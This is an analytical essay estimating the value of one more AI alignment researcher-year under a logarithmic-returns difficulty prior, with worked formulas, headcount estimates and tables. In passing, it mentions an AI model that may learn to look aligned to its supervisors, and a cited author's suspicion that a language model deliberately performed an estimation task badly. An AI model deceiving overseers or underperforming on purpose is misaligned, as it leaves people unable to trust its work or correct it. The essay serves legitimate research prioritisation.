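# How the assumed range of alignment difficulty changes logarithmic-returns estimates of a researcher's value

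## The logarithmic-returns model of alignment effort

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals: task reliability (a system competently does what its developers intend), social judiciousness (a deployed system does not create or worsen harmful social trends) and takeover avoidance (a very capable system does not steer the world towards outcomes people would reject). These ideals can conflict. For example, training a chatbot to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable, but someone worried about takeover may object because the training also makes a possibly misaligned system more competent.

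Estimates of the value of one more alignment researcher apply best to avoiding AI takeover, because that goal comes closest to having a definite endpoint. Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) describes that endpoint as a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at almost everything) that does what people ask in the way they mean it.

Nobody knows how much work solving alignment would take, even to an order of magnitude. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew a scale of difficulty with five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP (a famous open question in computer science) and impossible. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) argues that the evidence has not ruled out Apollo-level difficulty. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, and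 that if the only remaining job were to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, alignment would be about as hard as the steam engine. But he thinks the field has mostly not met the hard parts yet, such as overseeing systems whose work humans cannot check. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel in November 2026 that he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

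*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) gives rough person-year estimates for the marks on Olah's scale, mostly obtained by asking language models. It puts steam-engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and all the rocketry leading up to and through Apollo at about 3.5 million. Its estimate for alignment work so far is between 3,600 and 27,000, with a geometric mean of about 10,000. One oddity in the scale is that P versus NP comes out near the steam engine, because solving it takes a new idea, which hiring more people does not reliably produce. Still, the Apollo estimate is more than a hundred times the steam-engine estimate, and informed people place alignment on both sides of that gap.

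Let D, the difficulty of alignment, be the total number of researcher-years needed to solve it. Let z be the number the world will have spent by the time it needs a solution, not counting the researcher being valued. One more researcher-year changes the outcome only if D is between z and z + 1. If D is lower, the field succeeds without the extra year, and if D is higher, it fails even with it. When the year does change the outcome, it is worth as much as solving alignment. Since nobody knows D, the value of the year is the probability that D is between z and z + 1, multiplied by the value of a solution. Estimating it therefore requires a difficulty prior, which is a probability distribution over D.

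### The threshold and the box

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, written for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) proposes a simple prior for cases like this. His model is for problems that people need to solve only once and that have no obvious class of similar, finished tasks to compare them with. His opening examples are fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture, machine superintelligence and writing down a concrete description of human values. He contrasts them with giving every child a laptop, which is hard, but whose cost a competent person could estimate.

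He starts by assuming that each problem stays wholly unsolved until the resources devoted to it reach a single threshold D, at which point it is wholly solved. He knows this is a simplification, since some resources do more than others and researchers get lucky or unlucky, but he expects those complications to change the answer little. A bigger question is whether success is binary at all, and when a reader asked about this, he agreed that binary success is not always a good model. For alignment, the assumption means that 99% of a solution is worth nothing, which is harsh, though less absurd for avoiding takeover than for making chatbots more reliable.

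Next, Cotton-Barratt puts D on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the effort by equal factors. He counts people as ignorant of D's order of magnitude if, for every effort X, they give at most a 30% chance that D lies between X and 10X. The 30% threshold is adjustable. Anyone this unsure has a wide, fairly smooth probability curve on this scale, probably with one peak. Because drawing the true curve is laborious and people are unsure even of how unsure they are, he replaces it with a rectangle that is flat between a lower bound x and an upper bound y and zero outside them. This is a log-uniform prior, which gives every doubling of effort between the bounds the same probability.

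The width of the box is w = ln(y/x), where ln is the natural logarithm. The area of a probability distribution must be 1, so the height is 1/w. The chance that the field succeeds by the time it has spent z is then the fraction of the box lying to the left of z:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose solving alignment takes between 1,000 (x) and 10,000,000 (y) researcher-years, and total effort (z) is 10,000. The ratio y/x is 10,000, so w is 9.21. The box covers four factors of ten with 25% probability in each, which passes the 30% test. A box covering only three would fail, because each would hold a third of the probability. Total effort has covered one of the four factors of ten, so the chance of success by z is 25%.

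### What one more researcher-year adds

The extra chance from one more unit of effort is the slope of that formula at z. Differentiating ln(z/x)/w with respect to z gives

marginal chance = 1 / (zw)

In the example this is 1/(10,000 × 9.21), or about 1.09 chances in 100,000 per researcher-year. Adding one year to 10,000 raises total effort by 0.01%, which is a step of 0.0001 on a natural-log scale 9.21 long. Someone who valued a solution at $1 trillion would therefore value the year at about $11 million. Because such small probabilities can support large estimates, it matters where they come from.

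Cotton-Barratt then asks what changes once people have spent z and failed. If they would have recognised success, they have learned that D is greater than z. Everything in the box to the left of z goes, and the remainder has to be scaled up until its area is 1 again. The part that remains had probability ln(y/z)/ln(y/x) before the news. Dividing the old marginal chance by that probability gives

[1/(z ln(y/x))] ÷ [ln(y/z)/ln(y/x)] = 1 / (z ln(y/z))

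and the lower bound x has dropped out. In the example ln(y/z) is ln(1,000), or 6.91, and the figure rises to about 1.45 chances in 100,000. That is the old figure divided by 0.75, because failure has eliminated a quarter of the possibilities. The formula depends on recognised success, the assumption that if somebody had already solved the problem, people would know. For alignment that is open to doubt.

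Cotton-Barratt's z is the effort made so far, but an alignment estimate needs z to be the total effort by the time the solution has to exist. Today's researchers know only that the effort up to today has failed. If 5,000 of the 10,000 researcher-years lie in the past, the box should lose only the part below 5,000, and the marginal chance at 10,000 becomes 1/(10,000 × ln(10,000,000/5,000)), or about 1.32 in 100,000. The figures of 1.09 and 1.45 are best read as the two ends of a range, the first for somebody who has learned nothing from past failure and the second for somebody at the deadline who knows that all 10,000 researcher-years have failed.

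The same box at different totals shows what "logarithmic returns" means.

| Total effort z (researcher-years) | Chance of success by z | Marginal chance per 100,000, prior | Marginal chance per 100,000, after recognised failure up to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 10,000 | 25% | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.109 | 0.217 |
| 1,000,000 | 75% | 0.0109 | 0.0434 |

Each tenfold increase in effort adds another 25 percentage points, and each researcher-year within it adds a tenth as much as one in the previous tenfold increase. This decline comes almost entirely from the factor 1/z. If an estimate of total effort is wrong by a factor of ten, the prior figure is also wrong by a factor of ten, with no logarithmic reduction in the error.

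So far all the belief has sat inside the box. Some of it may belong elsewhere. Alignment might come out solved with no effort beyond what developers make anyway; it might be impossible; or it might be possible but need more than any plausible field could supply. In none of those worlds does one more researcher-year at z make a difference. Let m, the middle weight, be the probability left for the box once those cases have taken their share. The marginal chance becomes

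m / (zw)

With m = 1 this is the baseline of 1.09 in 100,000, and with m = 0.5 it is 0.54.

In the comments on the Global Priorities Project's crosspost of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a reader asked how long to practise a Harry Potter spell before it worked. Cotton-Barratt answered that his model assumed the task was possible, and that if it is possible only with probability p, working on it is worth exactly p times what it would be worth if it were certainly possible. Repeated failure should also lower p, but he thought people could mostly skip that calculation and base today's decision on their best current estimate of the chance that the task is impossible.

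### Where the box stops fitting

Cotton-Barratt defends the flat prior as a local approximation, not as anybody's true belief. A flat line over an endless scale has infinite area, so it cannot be a probability distribution, and a box avoids this only by having two sharp edges that nobody believes in. But a smooth, wide curve is roughly level over any short stretch, and in his drawn example the box stays within about a factor of two of the curve over the central range. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, calls the models quite crude but easy to work with, and a starting point for something better. One alternative was already available: the Pareto distribution, which has no upper edge and also gives a marginal chance proportional to 1/z.

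He expected the model to have problems near the ends of the difficulty range. If a task combines a part of wholly unknown difficulty with a routine part that always takes 1,000 units of effort, the total cannot be below 1,000, and probability may be concentrated just above it. If a slow, dependable method takes 100,000 units and a quicker one might exist, probability is spread out below 100,000, with a spike at 100,000. In either case, doublings of effort are no longer all worth the same. Alignment could easily have the low-end problem if every solution must include a fixed programme of testing.

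Another difficulty is that people often have evidence about the near future beyond the fact that they have not succeeded yet. He gives the example of fusion, where an extra $100 today clearly will not solve the problem today, whatever the formula gives. He sets this aside because the value of fusion research depends on the whole later course of the work, to which the near future contributes little. That reply is weaker for a problem with a deadline, where only the density of the prior at z matters. Christiano told Patel he saw roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If the deadline is that close, z is barely above what the field has already spent, and a researcher who can see that no solution is close should estimate a lower marginal chance than the box gives.

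The single-threshold model is also easy to confuse with a separate claim about whole fields. Cotton-Barratt's *Theory behind logarithmic returns* considers an area with many unrelated problems, whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude and whose benefits have little to do with their difficulties. If people solve them roughly from easiest to hardest, each doubling of resources adds about the same total benefit, and an observer could check this afterwards by counting results. The box instead describes beliefs about one problem before it is solved, and the actual record will show a single jump. Cotton-Barratt recommends the box when one discovery outweighs all the others, which is how people who speak of "solving alignment" picture it. Logarithmic growth in published alignment results would therefore be poor evidence that the box is right.

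### Fusion, and the claim that the logarithm forgives

Cotton-Barratt's follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), converts the chances of success into monetary value, using fusion as the example. Fusion has no deadline, so if researchers would eventually succeed anyway, an extra dollar mostly brings the date forward. Its value is the benefit the world gets from having fusion that much earlier.

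He assumes that other funders do not react to the extra dollar, that their spending grows at a steady rate, and that the benefit is the same whenever the solution arrives. If the solution would come in year n, an extra dollar now moves it forward by 1/R(n) years, where R(n) is that year's spending. Because spending grows steadily, each year crosses an equal stretch of the logarithmic scale, so each year has the same chance of success until the total reaches y. Adding up the years, the growth rate cancels, and what remains is approximately

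value per dollar = (B / R) × p / ln(y/z)

Here B is the annual benefit, R is current annual spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. For fusion, he assumes annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success within 100 times present resources. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the result is 200 × 0.5/4.6, or about $22 of benefit for every dollar spent. He takes this as a sign that the world may be underinvesting in fusion and that a more careful calculation would be worthwhile.

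The formula splits into the three factors that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours already used informally to compare causes. B is the scale of the problem, 1/R is how neglected it is, and p/ln(y/z) is its tractability, meaning how much progress extra work makes on it. An alignment estimate with a deadline has a different multiplier but contains the same logarithm of an effort ratio.

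The part of the estimate that involves the most guesswork is how much more work a problem needs. Cotton-Barratt argues that errors in this guess will not matter very much, because it enters through a logarithm and can hardly change the final answer by more than an order of magnitude or so. His own example supports this. Changing "100 times present resources" to "10,000 times", with everything else the same, lowers the return from $22 to $11, so a hundredfold error about difficulty changes the result by a factor of two.

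If the claim carries over to alignment, people who disagree about the required effort by factors of a hundred could still roughly agree on what a researcher is worth. He attached conditions to the claim, however. The problem must plausibly be soluble, and it must be possible that it is easy, even if it may also be extremely hard. He multiplies tractability by a further factor, θ, for how badly the box fits at the present level of effort, and says that either a tiny p or a tiny θ can "kill" the tractability. Tractability is directly proportional to both. Cutting the chance of success in the fusion example from 50% to 5%, with the same hundredfold range, reduces the $22 to about $2. Olah's scale for alignment runs from "trivial" to "impossible", and any probability assigned to those two endpoints is subtracted from m.

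## Choosing a unit of effort and plausible bounds

Total effort z is outside the logarithm, so an error in z changes the estimated value of a researcher-year by the same factor. Deciding whose work counts as a researcher-year is therefore at least as important as deciding whether alignment is as hard as Apollo.

### Whose work counts

Published counts of the field differ widely. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found 20,690 authors on 6,442 papers. Both could be right, because nearly half of those papers are purely about AI ethics, and someone who spent two weeks on one paper counts as one author but contributed only about a twenty-fifth of a researcher-year.

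Most estimates start from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which lists the organisations working on AI safety and estimates the full-time equivalents at each (two half-time people make one). The total was about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work, compared with 300 and 100 in a similar exercise in 2022. Technical staff had grown by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%. When a commenter pointed out that many academics do safety work outside safety organisations, McAleese agreed that the figure counts only people at those organisations.

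80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes growth from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. It relies on McAleese for the later figure, so it is not an independent check on that figure.

Headcounts for 2026 are harder to find. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviews documents collected in April, warns that the only sources on some questions are outdated or unreliable. It reports that 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in the field during 2026. If each of them works full time for three months, that is 500 to 625 researcher-years, about as much as the whole technical field supplies in a year by McAleese's estimate. A count based on organisation charts would leave out nearly all of the fellows' work.

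Paper counts also suggest that a lot of work happens outside the listed organisations. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 safety papers at the conferences it studied in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rough doubling every year. *Brainrot* (2026) used a different set of conferences and its own definition of safety, and counted about 600 papers in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. I would not convert either series into researcher-years, since nobody knows how much work a typical paper represents. But McAleese's 600 technical staff would each have to produce more than three papers a year to account for *Brainrot*'s 2025 total.

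A headcount is also a yearly rate, whereas the model needs a running total. If a field has always grown at a yearly rate g and now employs N people, the work it has done so far is about

N / ln(1 + g)

For McAleese's 600 technical staff and 21% growth, this gives about 3,150 researcher-years. The 500 non-technical staff add about 1,900 if their 30% growth held throughout, for a total of roughly 5,000.

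*How hard a problem is alignment* uses a broader unit that includes universities, companies, government institutes and independent researchers. It counts anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety as the appropriate fraction of a person. Its author asked language models to adjust McAleese's numbers to this unit. Claude's ranges fell between 3,800 and 12,600 person-years, while three ChatGPT runs gave 3,500 to 7,900, 9,000 to 23,000, and 12,000 to 26,000. The estimates differed mostly in how far they scaled up McAleese's numbers. The author never found a clear reason for this and wondered whether one of the models was deliberately doing the job badly.

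The published range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years combines the lowest low estimate with the highest high estimate and adds between 100 and 1,200 person-years for research into how language models learn. These estimates are guesses, mostly based on the same source, so there is no reason to read the range as a 90% interval. The lower bound looks too low, because Claude gave 5,000 to 7,500 for McAleese's narrower definition, and a broader definition must include at least as much work. The central figure of about 10,000 is reasonable enough for a worked example.

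### What happens when the units differ

Suppose that people need a solution today, and that the correct count of all relevant work is 10,000 researcher-years. An analyst sets the bounds at 1,000 and 10,000,000 with all of that work in mind, but enters 3,000 for z by counting only the work of technical staff at safety organisations.

| | z in the same unit as the bounds | z counts only technical safety staff |
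|---|---|---|
| Total effort z | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of success by z | 25% | 12% |
| Marginal chance per 100,000 | 1.09 | 3.62 |

The mixed estimate halves the field's apparent chance of having succeeded and inflates a researcher's apparent value more than threefold, by exactly the ratio of the two counts. The formula doesn't show the mistake, because 3,000 is a sensible number of researcher-years.

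Converting the bounds to the narrow unit as well corrects the chance of success but not the estimate for a single hire. If each year of listed staff time has come with a fixed amount of outside work, the bounds become 300 and 3,000,000, and the chance of success returns to 25%, as it should, since it doesn't depend on the unit. The marginal chance is still 3.62 in 100,000, but it now describes one more staff-year together with the 2.3 years of outside work that have accompanied each staff-year so far. A new hire at a safety organisation probably does not add that outside work, so the analyst has to divide by 3.33 to get the figure for the hire alone, which is again 1.09 in 100,000.

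The effort of the researcher being valued must therefore be measured in the same unit as z, x and y. A mismatch between the two bounds changes the estimate less, because it affects only w. If y were too large by the same factor of 3.33, w would rise from 9.21 to 10.41 and the estimate would fall by about 12%.

### Effort so far and effort by the deadline

The 10,000 in *how hard a problem is alignment* is the amount of work already done, which equals z only if the deadline is now. In a growing field, the difference between the two increases quickly as the deadline gets later.

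If the field keeps growing at 20% a year, as it has on this account, both its yearly work and its running total will be about 2.5 times as large in five years. At 50% a year, the workforce would be 7.6 times as large, but the total would be only about four times as large, because most of the extra people would arrive late in the period. If z starts at 10,000, it would reach about 25,000 at 20% growth and 40,000 at 50%.

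The author guesses that 5 to 20 years are left. The results below assume 20% growth and bounds fixed at 1,000 and 10,000,000.

| Time until people need a solution | Total effort z | Marginal chance per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1.09 |
| 5 years | 25,000 | 0.44 |
| 10 years | 62,000 | 0.18 |
| 20 years | 383,000 | 0.028 |

The value of a researcher-year falls by a factor of 15 between the 5-year and 20-year rows, with no change in beliefs about how hard alignment is. Readers can therefore easily mistake a disagreement about timelines for one about difficulty here.

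At 20% growth, z takes between 12 and 13 years to rise from 10,000 to 100,000. The marginal chance falls tenfold in that time, so the value of a researcher-year drops from about $11 million in the earlier example to $1.1 million. If people know that the first 10,000 researcher-years failed, the figure also falls tenfold, from 1.45 to 0.145.

Work by AI systems makes z even harder to estimate. *How hard a problem is alignment* suggests that reasonably trustworthy AI systems close to human ability might contribute millions of person-years of alignment work within a few years, while people still did the planning, supervision and checking. If that work counts towards z, z could pass 1,000,000, and one more year of human work would add about 0.01 chances in 100,000. An analyst could instead count only human work, but then the bounds must also cover only the human part of the job, which might be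 far smaller than an Apollo programme. Either choice is defensible, but leaving AI work out of z while keeping an upper bound that includes it repeats the mistake in the staff-count example, possibly on a much larger scale.

### What finished projects suggest about the bounds

No alignment project has been finished, so the obvious way to choose x and y is to look at other large technical efforts. *How hard a problem is alignment* does this for three of the marks on Olah's scale.

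| Project | Person-years | Work included |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 | People working mainly on safety, including inspectors |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo, 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million | All the engineering |
| P versus NP | 6,000–60,000 | Projected total, with 3,000–6,000 spent so far |
| Alignment so far | 3,600–27,000 | Safety and alignment work, plus some learning theory |

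The figure for P versus NP is the weakest of these rough, largely machine-generated estimates, because the problem was still open in early December 2026. The projected total depends on a guess at how much of the work has been done, which the author calls very arbitrary. The numbers imply a fraction between a tenth and a half.

The steam-engine and Apollo figures also use different units, as the author acknowledges. The steam-engine estimate covers only safety work, while the Apollo estimate covers all the work because safety is hard to separate from getting to the Moon. This difference accounts for some of the hundredfold gap between them. A safety-only figure for Apollo would be lower, and a figure for all steam-engine development would be higher.

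Another problem with the steam figure is that boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of its person-years, while the scientists who developed thermodynamics account for only 500 to 1,200. Without the inspectors, the listed items total between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years. On that narrower count, alignment has probably already used more effort than steam-engine safety ever needed. Inspectors belong in the comparison only if "solving alignment" includes the later equivalent of boiler inspection, such as routine testing of each new system. In that case, z should include future testers too.

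The post then compares how far each field had got after similar amounts of work. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and the outline of a solution, but 75–88% of the work still lay ahead. It reached 10,000 in the 1880s, when the work was nearly finished. Rocketry reached 10,000 around 1950, when engineers in the United States were test-firing captured V-2 missiles and starting to design a better one. The author thinks alignment is less advanced than steam-engine safety was but more advanced than rocketry was, and so probably needs an amount of work between the two.

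The author also guesses that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding the laborious detailed work, and describes both figures as gut feelings. If 10,000 researcher-years were 10% of the job, the whole job would take 100,000. Using the full range for past work instead of 10,000 gives a total of 36,000 to 270,000. Dividing 10,000 by 0.2 gives 50,000, but the 20% excludes the laborious work and the 10,000 may include some of it.

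The guess of 100,000 is halfway between 1,000 and 10,000,000 on a logarithmic scale, so the worked example treats alignment as equally likely to be easier or harder than that. Its upper bound is about three times the Apollo estimate, which allows for alignment being harder than the largest project in the table but doesn't imply that any field could supply that much work. The lower bound makes sense as a belief from before anyone had tried to solve alignment, although ten times that much work has now been done and alignment remains unsolved.

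The 36,000 to 270,000 range has the same midpoint but is too narrow to use as the bounds. It reflects only the uncertainty about past work and holds the 10% fixed, although the 10% is surely the less certain number. It also spans less than a factor of ten, which is far too confident for a problem whose difficulty people claim not to know to within an order of magnitude.

### Why a ranking is not yet a scale of effort

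Olah's five marks came with a curve showing how people at Anthropic distribute their belief about alignment's difficulty. *How hard a problem is alignment* describes the curve as highest between the steam engine and Apollo, with a second hump around "impossible". The curve can't be read directly as a difficulty prior, because its horizontal axis is a row of names, and these are not in order of effort, as the misplaced P versus NP shows.

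*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands the scale by replacing the historical projects with alignment techniques. A scenario's level is set by the first technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI that could profoundly change the world.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing special, because capable models follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
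| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
| 3 | Human feedback supplemented by feedback from AI systems |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight improved by AI research assistants |
| 6 | Oversight that also examines a model's internal processes |
| 7 | Experiments on contained but potentially catastrophic systems |
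| 8 | Theory developed in advance, because experiments would be useless or unsafe |
| 9 | A new kind of AI in place of deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The list has two important breaks. After level 3, good behaviour is no longer adequate evidence of alignment, since a model may have learned to look good to its supervisors. After level 7, systems become capable so suddenly that earlier methods stop working. When the scale first appeared, in the era of GPT-4, it placed the techniques then in use between levels 2 and 3.

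This is more useful than Olah's original for deciding what to work on, but it does not give the amount of work. The scale is explicitly ordinal, so it ranks the levels without measuring the distances between them. Its author suspects big jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8, but does not know how hard each technique will be to develop, and says methods for examining a model's internals might be much easier than scalable oversight. Since later levels generally build on earlier ones, total effort should not fall as the level rises, but it might barely increase or increase a hundredfold.

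To see how much this matters, suppose somebody gives a 10% chance to alignment being a level 5 problem. They then need to say how much total effort level 5 problems take. If the answer is anywhere from 3,000 to 30,000 researcher-years, with the 10% spread evenly over the logarithm, the marginal chance at z = 10,000 is

0.10 / (10,000 × ln(10)) = 0.43 in 100,000

If level 5 problems take between 9,000 and 11,000, the same 10% is packed into a much shorter stretch, and the figure becomes

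0.10 / (10,000 × ln(11/9)) = 4.98 in 100,000

Those two people agree about which technique will be enough and how likely that is, yet one values the next researcher-year more than eleven times as highly. If they both thought level 5 problems took at least 50,000 researcher-years, this 10% would add nothing at z = 10,000. A survey of researchers' favourite levels would therefore need a second question, about how many researcher-years separate one level from the next, before anyone could use it to estimate a researcher's value.

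## How moving the bounds changes the value of one more researcher

In the level 5 example, squeezing the same 10% of belief into a shorter stretch of effort made the next researcher-year more than eleven times as valuable. A whole box behaves the same way. If extra work raises total effort from z₀ to z₁, and both totals lie inside the box, the chance of success rises by

ln(z₁/z₀) / w

For a given amount of work, the gain is therefore inversely proportional to the width of the prior. Someone whose prior spans eight factors of ten should expect half as much from the work as someone whose prior spans four, because the wider prior puts half as much probability on the range that the work covers.

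### Best guesses and averages

Treating a best guess of alignment's difficulty as exact can overstate the value of joining a large effort. Suppose a group can add 5,000 researcher-years to the 10,000 that others will supply, and its best guess is that alignment needs 12,000. If the guess were exact, the group would turn certain failure into certain success, and the whole value of a solution would depend on its work. But if the group's uncertainty is as wide as the box in the running example, its work raises the chance of success by ln(1.5)/9.21, or 4.4 percentage points. Relying on the best guess would then overstate the value of the work by a factor of about 23.

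A best guess can also make useful work look worthless. If the group guesses that alignment will take 100,000 researcher-years, the midpoint of the running example's box, then going from 10,000 to 15,000 appears to achieve nothing. The box still gives that increase 4.4 points, because alignment may be much easier than the guess. Undervaluing work this way is probably the more likely mistake for alignment. The gut feeling that the work is 10–20% done implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 researcher-years. Anyone who took that range literally would conclude that one more researcher cannot matter until the field has done five times as much work as it has so far.

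The group still probably won't determine whether alignment gets solved. There is a 25% chance that others solve it without the group and a 71% chance that it stays unsolved even with the group's help. But if a solution is worth $1 trillion, the remaining 4.4% chance that the group makes the difference is worth $44 billion, so the work can be well worth doing.

Another shortcut is to divide the whole field's chance of success by the number of people in it. *Expected ethical value of a career in ai safety* did this, starting from a 10% chance that alignment researchers prevent a disaster that would otherwise happen. A commenter objected that 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 people have, so the average researcher contributes more than the next one will, and the author added a correction.

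In the running example, the first 10,000 researcher-years produce a 25% chance of success, an average of 2.5 in 100,000 each, while the next one adds 1.09 in 100,000. The average divided by the value of the next year is ln(z/x), which depends on the lower bound but not the upper one. If x were 5,000, the average would be 0.91 in 100,000 and the next year would add 1.32. The shortcut would then underestimate the next year's value, because its average includes 5,000 years that had no chance of being enough.

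The commenter suggested spreading belief over doublings of total effort, and tried out the assumption that the next doubling cuts the remaining risk by 5–10%. Choosing such a number implies an upper bound. In the box, doubling effort from z removes a fraction ln(2)/ln(y/z) of the remaining risk. A 10% cut means that y is about 1,000 times z, as in the running example, and a 5% cut means that y is about a million times z. So raising the upper bound a thousandfold from the running example halves the estimated cut from the next doubling.

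### Moving one bound at a time

The table keeps z at 10,000 and changes only the bounds. The last column assumes that people would have recognised success, so they know that the 10,000 researcher-years have failed.

| Lower bound x | Upper bound y | Factors of ten spanned | Chance of success by z | Marginal chance per 100,000, prior | Marginal chance per 100,000, after recognised failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
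| 1,000 | 10 million | 4 | 25% | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 1.3 | 77% | 3.34 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 50% | 2.17 | 4.34 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 3 | 33% | 1.45 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 5 | 20% | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 6 | 17% | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 10 million | 7 | 57% | 0.62 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 10 million | 5 | 40% | 0.87 | 1.45 |
| 5,000 | 10 million | 3.3 | 9% | 1.32 | 1.45 |
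| 20,000 | 10 million | 2.7 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 50 million | 4 | 7.5% | 1.09 | 1.17 |

Raising y from 10 million to 1 billion lowers the prior figure by a third, from 1.09 to 0.72. The range grows from four factors of ten to six, so each factor of ten gets two-thirds as much probability as before. If a solution is worth $1 trillion, the value of a researcher-year falls from about $11 million to $7 million. Another hundredfold increase in y would lower the value by only a quarter, because the range would already span six factors of ten.

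Widening the range from x to y would cut the estimated value of one more researcher tenfold only if the range spanned 40 factors of ten. With x at 1,000, y would be 10⁴³ researcher-years. If each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had done alignment research for 50 years, the total would be only 5 × 10¹². Nobody who argues that alignment is very hard has such a high upper bound in mind. They are more likely to think that alignment is impossible, or to put most of their belief far above z, and widening the range expresses either view poorly.

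Because of the logarithm, even large errors about difficulty change the estimate comparatively little. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) relies on this when it compares safety work for AI that might arrive within two decades with safety work for AI that might arrive in the following five decades. It leaves the spread of difficulty out of its simple model because even a spread of six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other could change the comparison by only a factor of two.

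He did not treat total effort the same way. Five estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, ranged from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total work on the later problem to work on the earlier one. This 21-fold difference directly affects the answer. He also warned that his models' results depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes a broader version of the claim. It starts with a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. A problem ten times less tractable would need about 1,000 times the resources for the same 10% chance, and the post argues that most problems people could solve in theory are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare.

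The baseline range spans ten doublings, or about three factors of ten. The hard extreme spans 100 doublings, or 30 factors of ten, and the easy extreme spans one doubling. The running example, at 7.5% per doubling, is close to the baseline. The argument assumes logarithmic returns, so it is not evidence for them. It does show that a flat prior would have to be implausibly wide before its width alone made alignment research look hopeless.

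Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without using a box. The essay asks how much people can do to make the long-term future go very well. It supposes that a good outcome has some objective chance p, which nobody knows, and that a unit of effort always shifts the odds by the same proportion. Effort then changes p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at even odds and tiny near 0 or 1. Averaged over someone's uncertainty about p, the effect is proportional to

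mean × (1 − mean) − variance

so for a fixed mean, more uncertainty always makes effort less effective. Someone certain that p is 50% gets 0.25. Someone who gives equal credence to 10% and 90% gets 0.09, a cut of 64%.

With its author's best-guess beliefs about a flourishing future, the cut is about 60%, and the essay describes such cuts as small even for beliefs that look almost totally polarised. But equal credence in 1% and 99% gives a cut of 96%, and someone certain that the outcome is already fixed, one way or the other, would expect effort to change nothing. A box avoids that extreme because its flat top always leaves some belief close to z.

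Nobody can look up the right width. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast people should develop AI, treats the protection provided by a month of safety research as its central unknown and points out that nobody has measured it. Some of this uncertainty doesn't affect a researcher's estimated value. If research were five times less productive than an analyst had assumed, both bounds would be five times higher, as in the last row of the table. The chance of success by z would fall from 25% to 7.5%, but the prior marginal chance would stay at 1.09 because the box would move without getting wider. Two analysts can therefore disagree by a factor of three about the field's chance of success and still put the same value on a researcher.

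### When the lower bound matters

In the table, lowering x from 1,000 to 1 cuts the prior figure from 1.09 to 0.62 and doesn't change the figure after recognised failure. A lower x puts more probability on alignment needing very little work. Anyone who cannot tell whether the problem has already been solved has to account for that possibility, because an extra year adds nothing if it has been. With x at 1, there is a 57% chance that the first 10,000 researcher-years are enough.

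If people can tell whether alignment has been solved, and know that 10,000 researcher-years have failed to solve it, a lower bound x below 10,000 no longer affects the estimate. The working lower bound is the larger of x and the effort known to have failed. An analyst who expects people to recognise success can therefore spend almost no time on x and should concentrate on the upper bound, y. An analyst who thinks a well-behaved AI system might already be aligned, with no way to confirm it, has to defend both bounds.

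The exception is a lower bound above z, where the marginal chance is zero with or without recognised failure. With x at 9,999, the next researcher-year adds 1.45 chances in 100,000, the most any lower bound can give in this example, but with x at 10,001 it adds nothing. Real beliefs don't have such a sharp cutoff, and a smooth prior would remove it.

A lower bound above total effort can still be realistic. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of COVID vaccines. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on finding and distributing a vaccine for it. Under logarithmic returns, going from $1 million to $2 million would be as valuable as going from $100 billion to $200 billion. But $2 million could not have paid to distribute a vaccine to billions of people, so the first increase had no appreciable chance of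 solving the problem.

The same commenter calls logarithmic returns an ignorance prior that people should drop once they understand a problem's structure. Early spending can also be valuable because it attracts later spending, but in the vaccine case far more money was obviously coming anyway.

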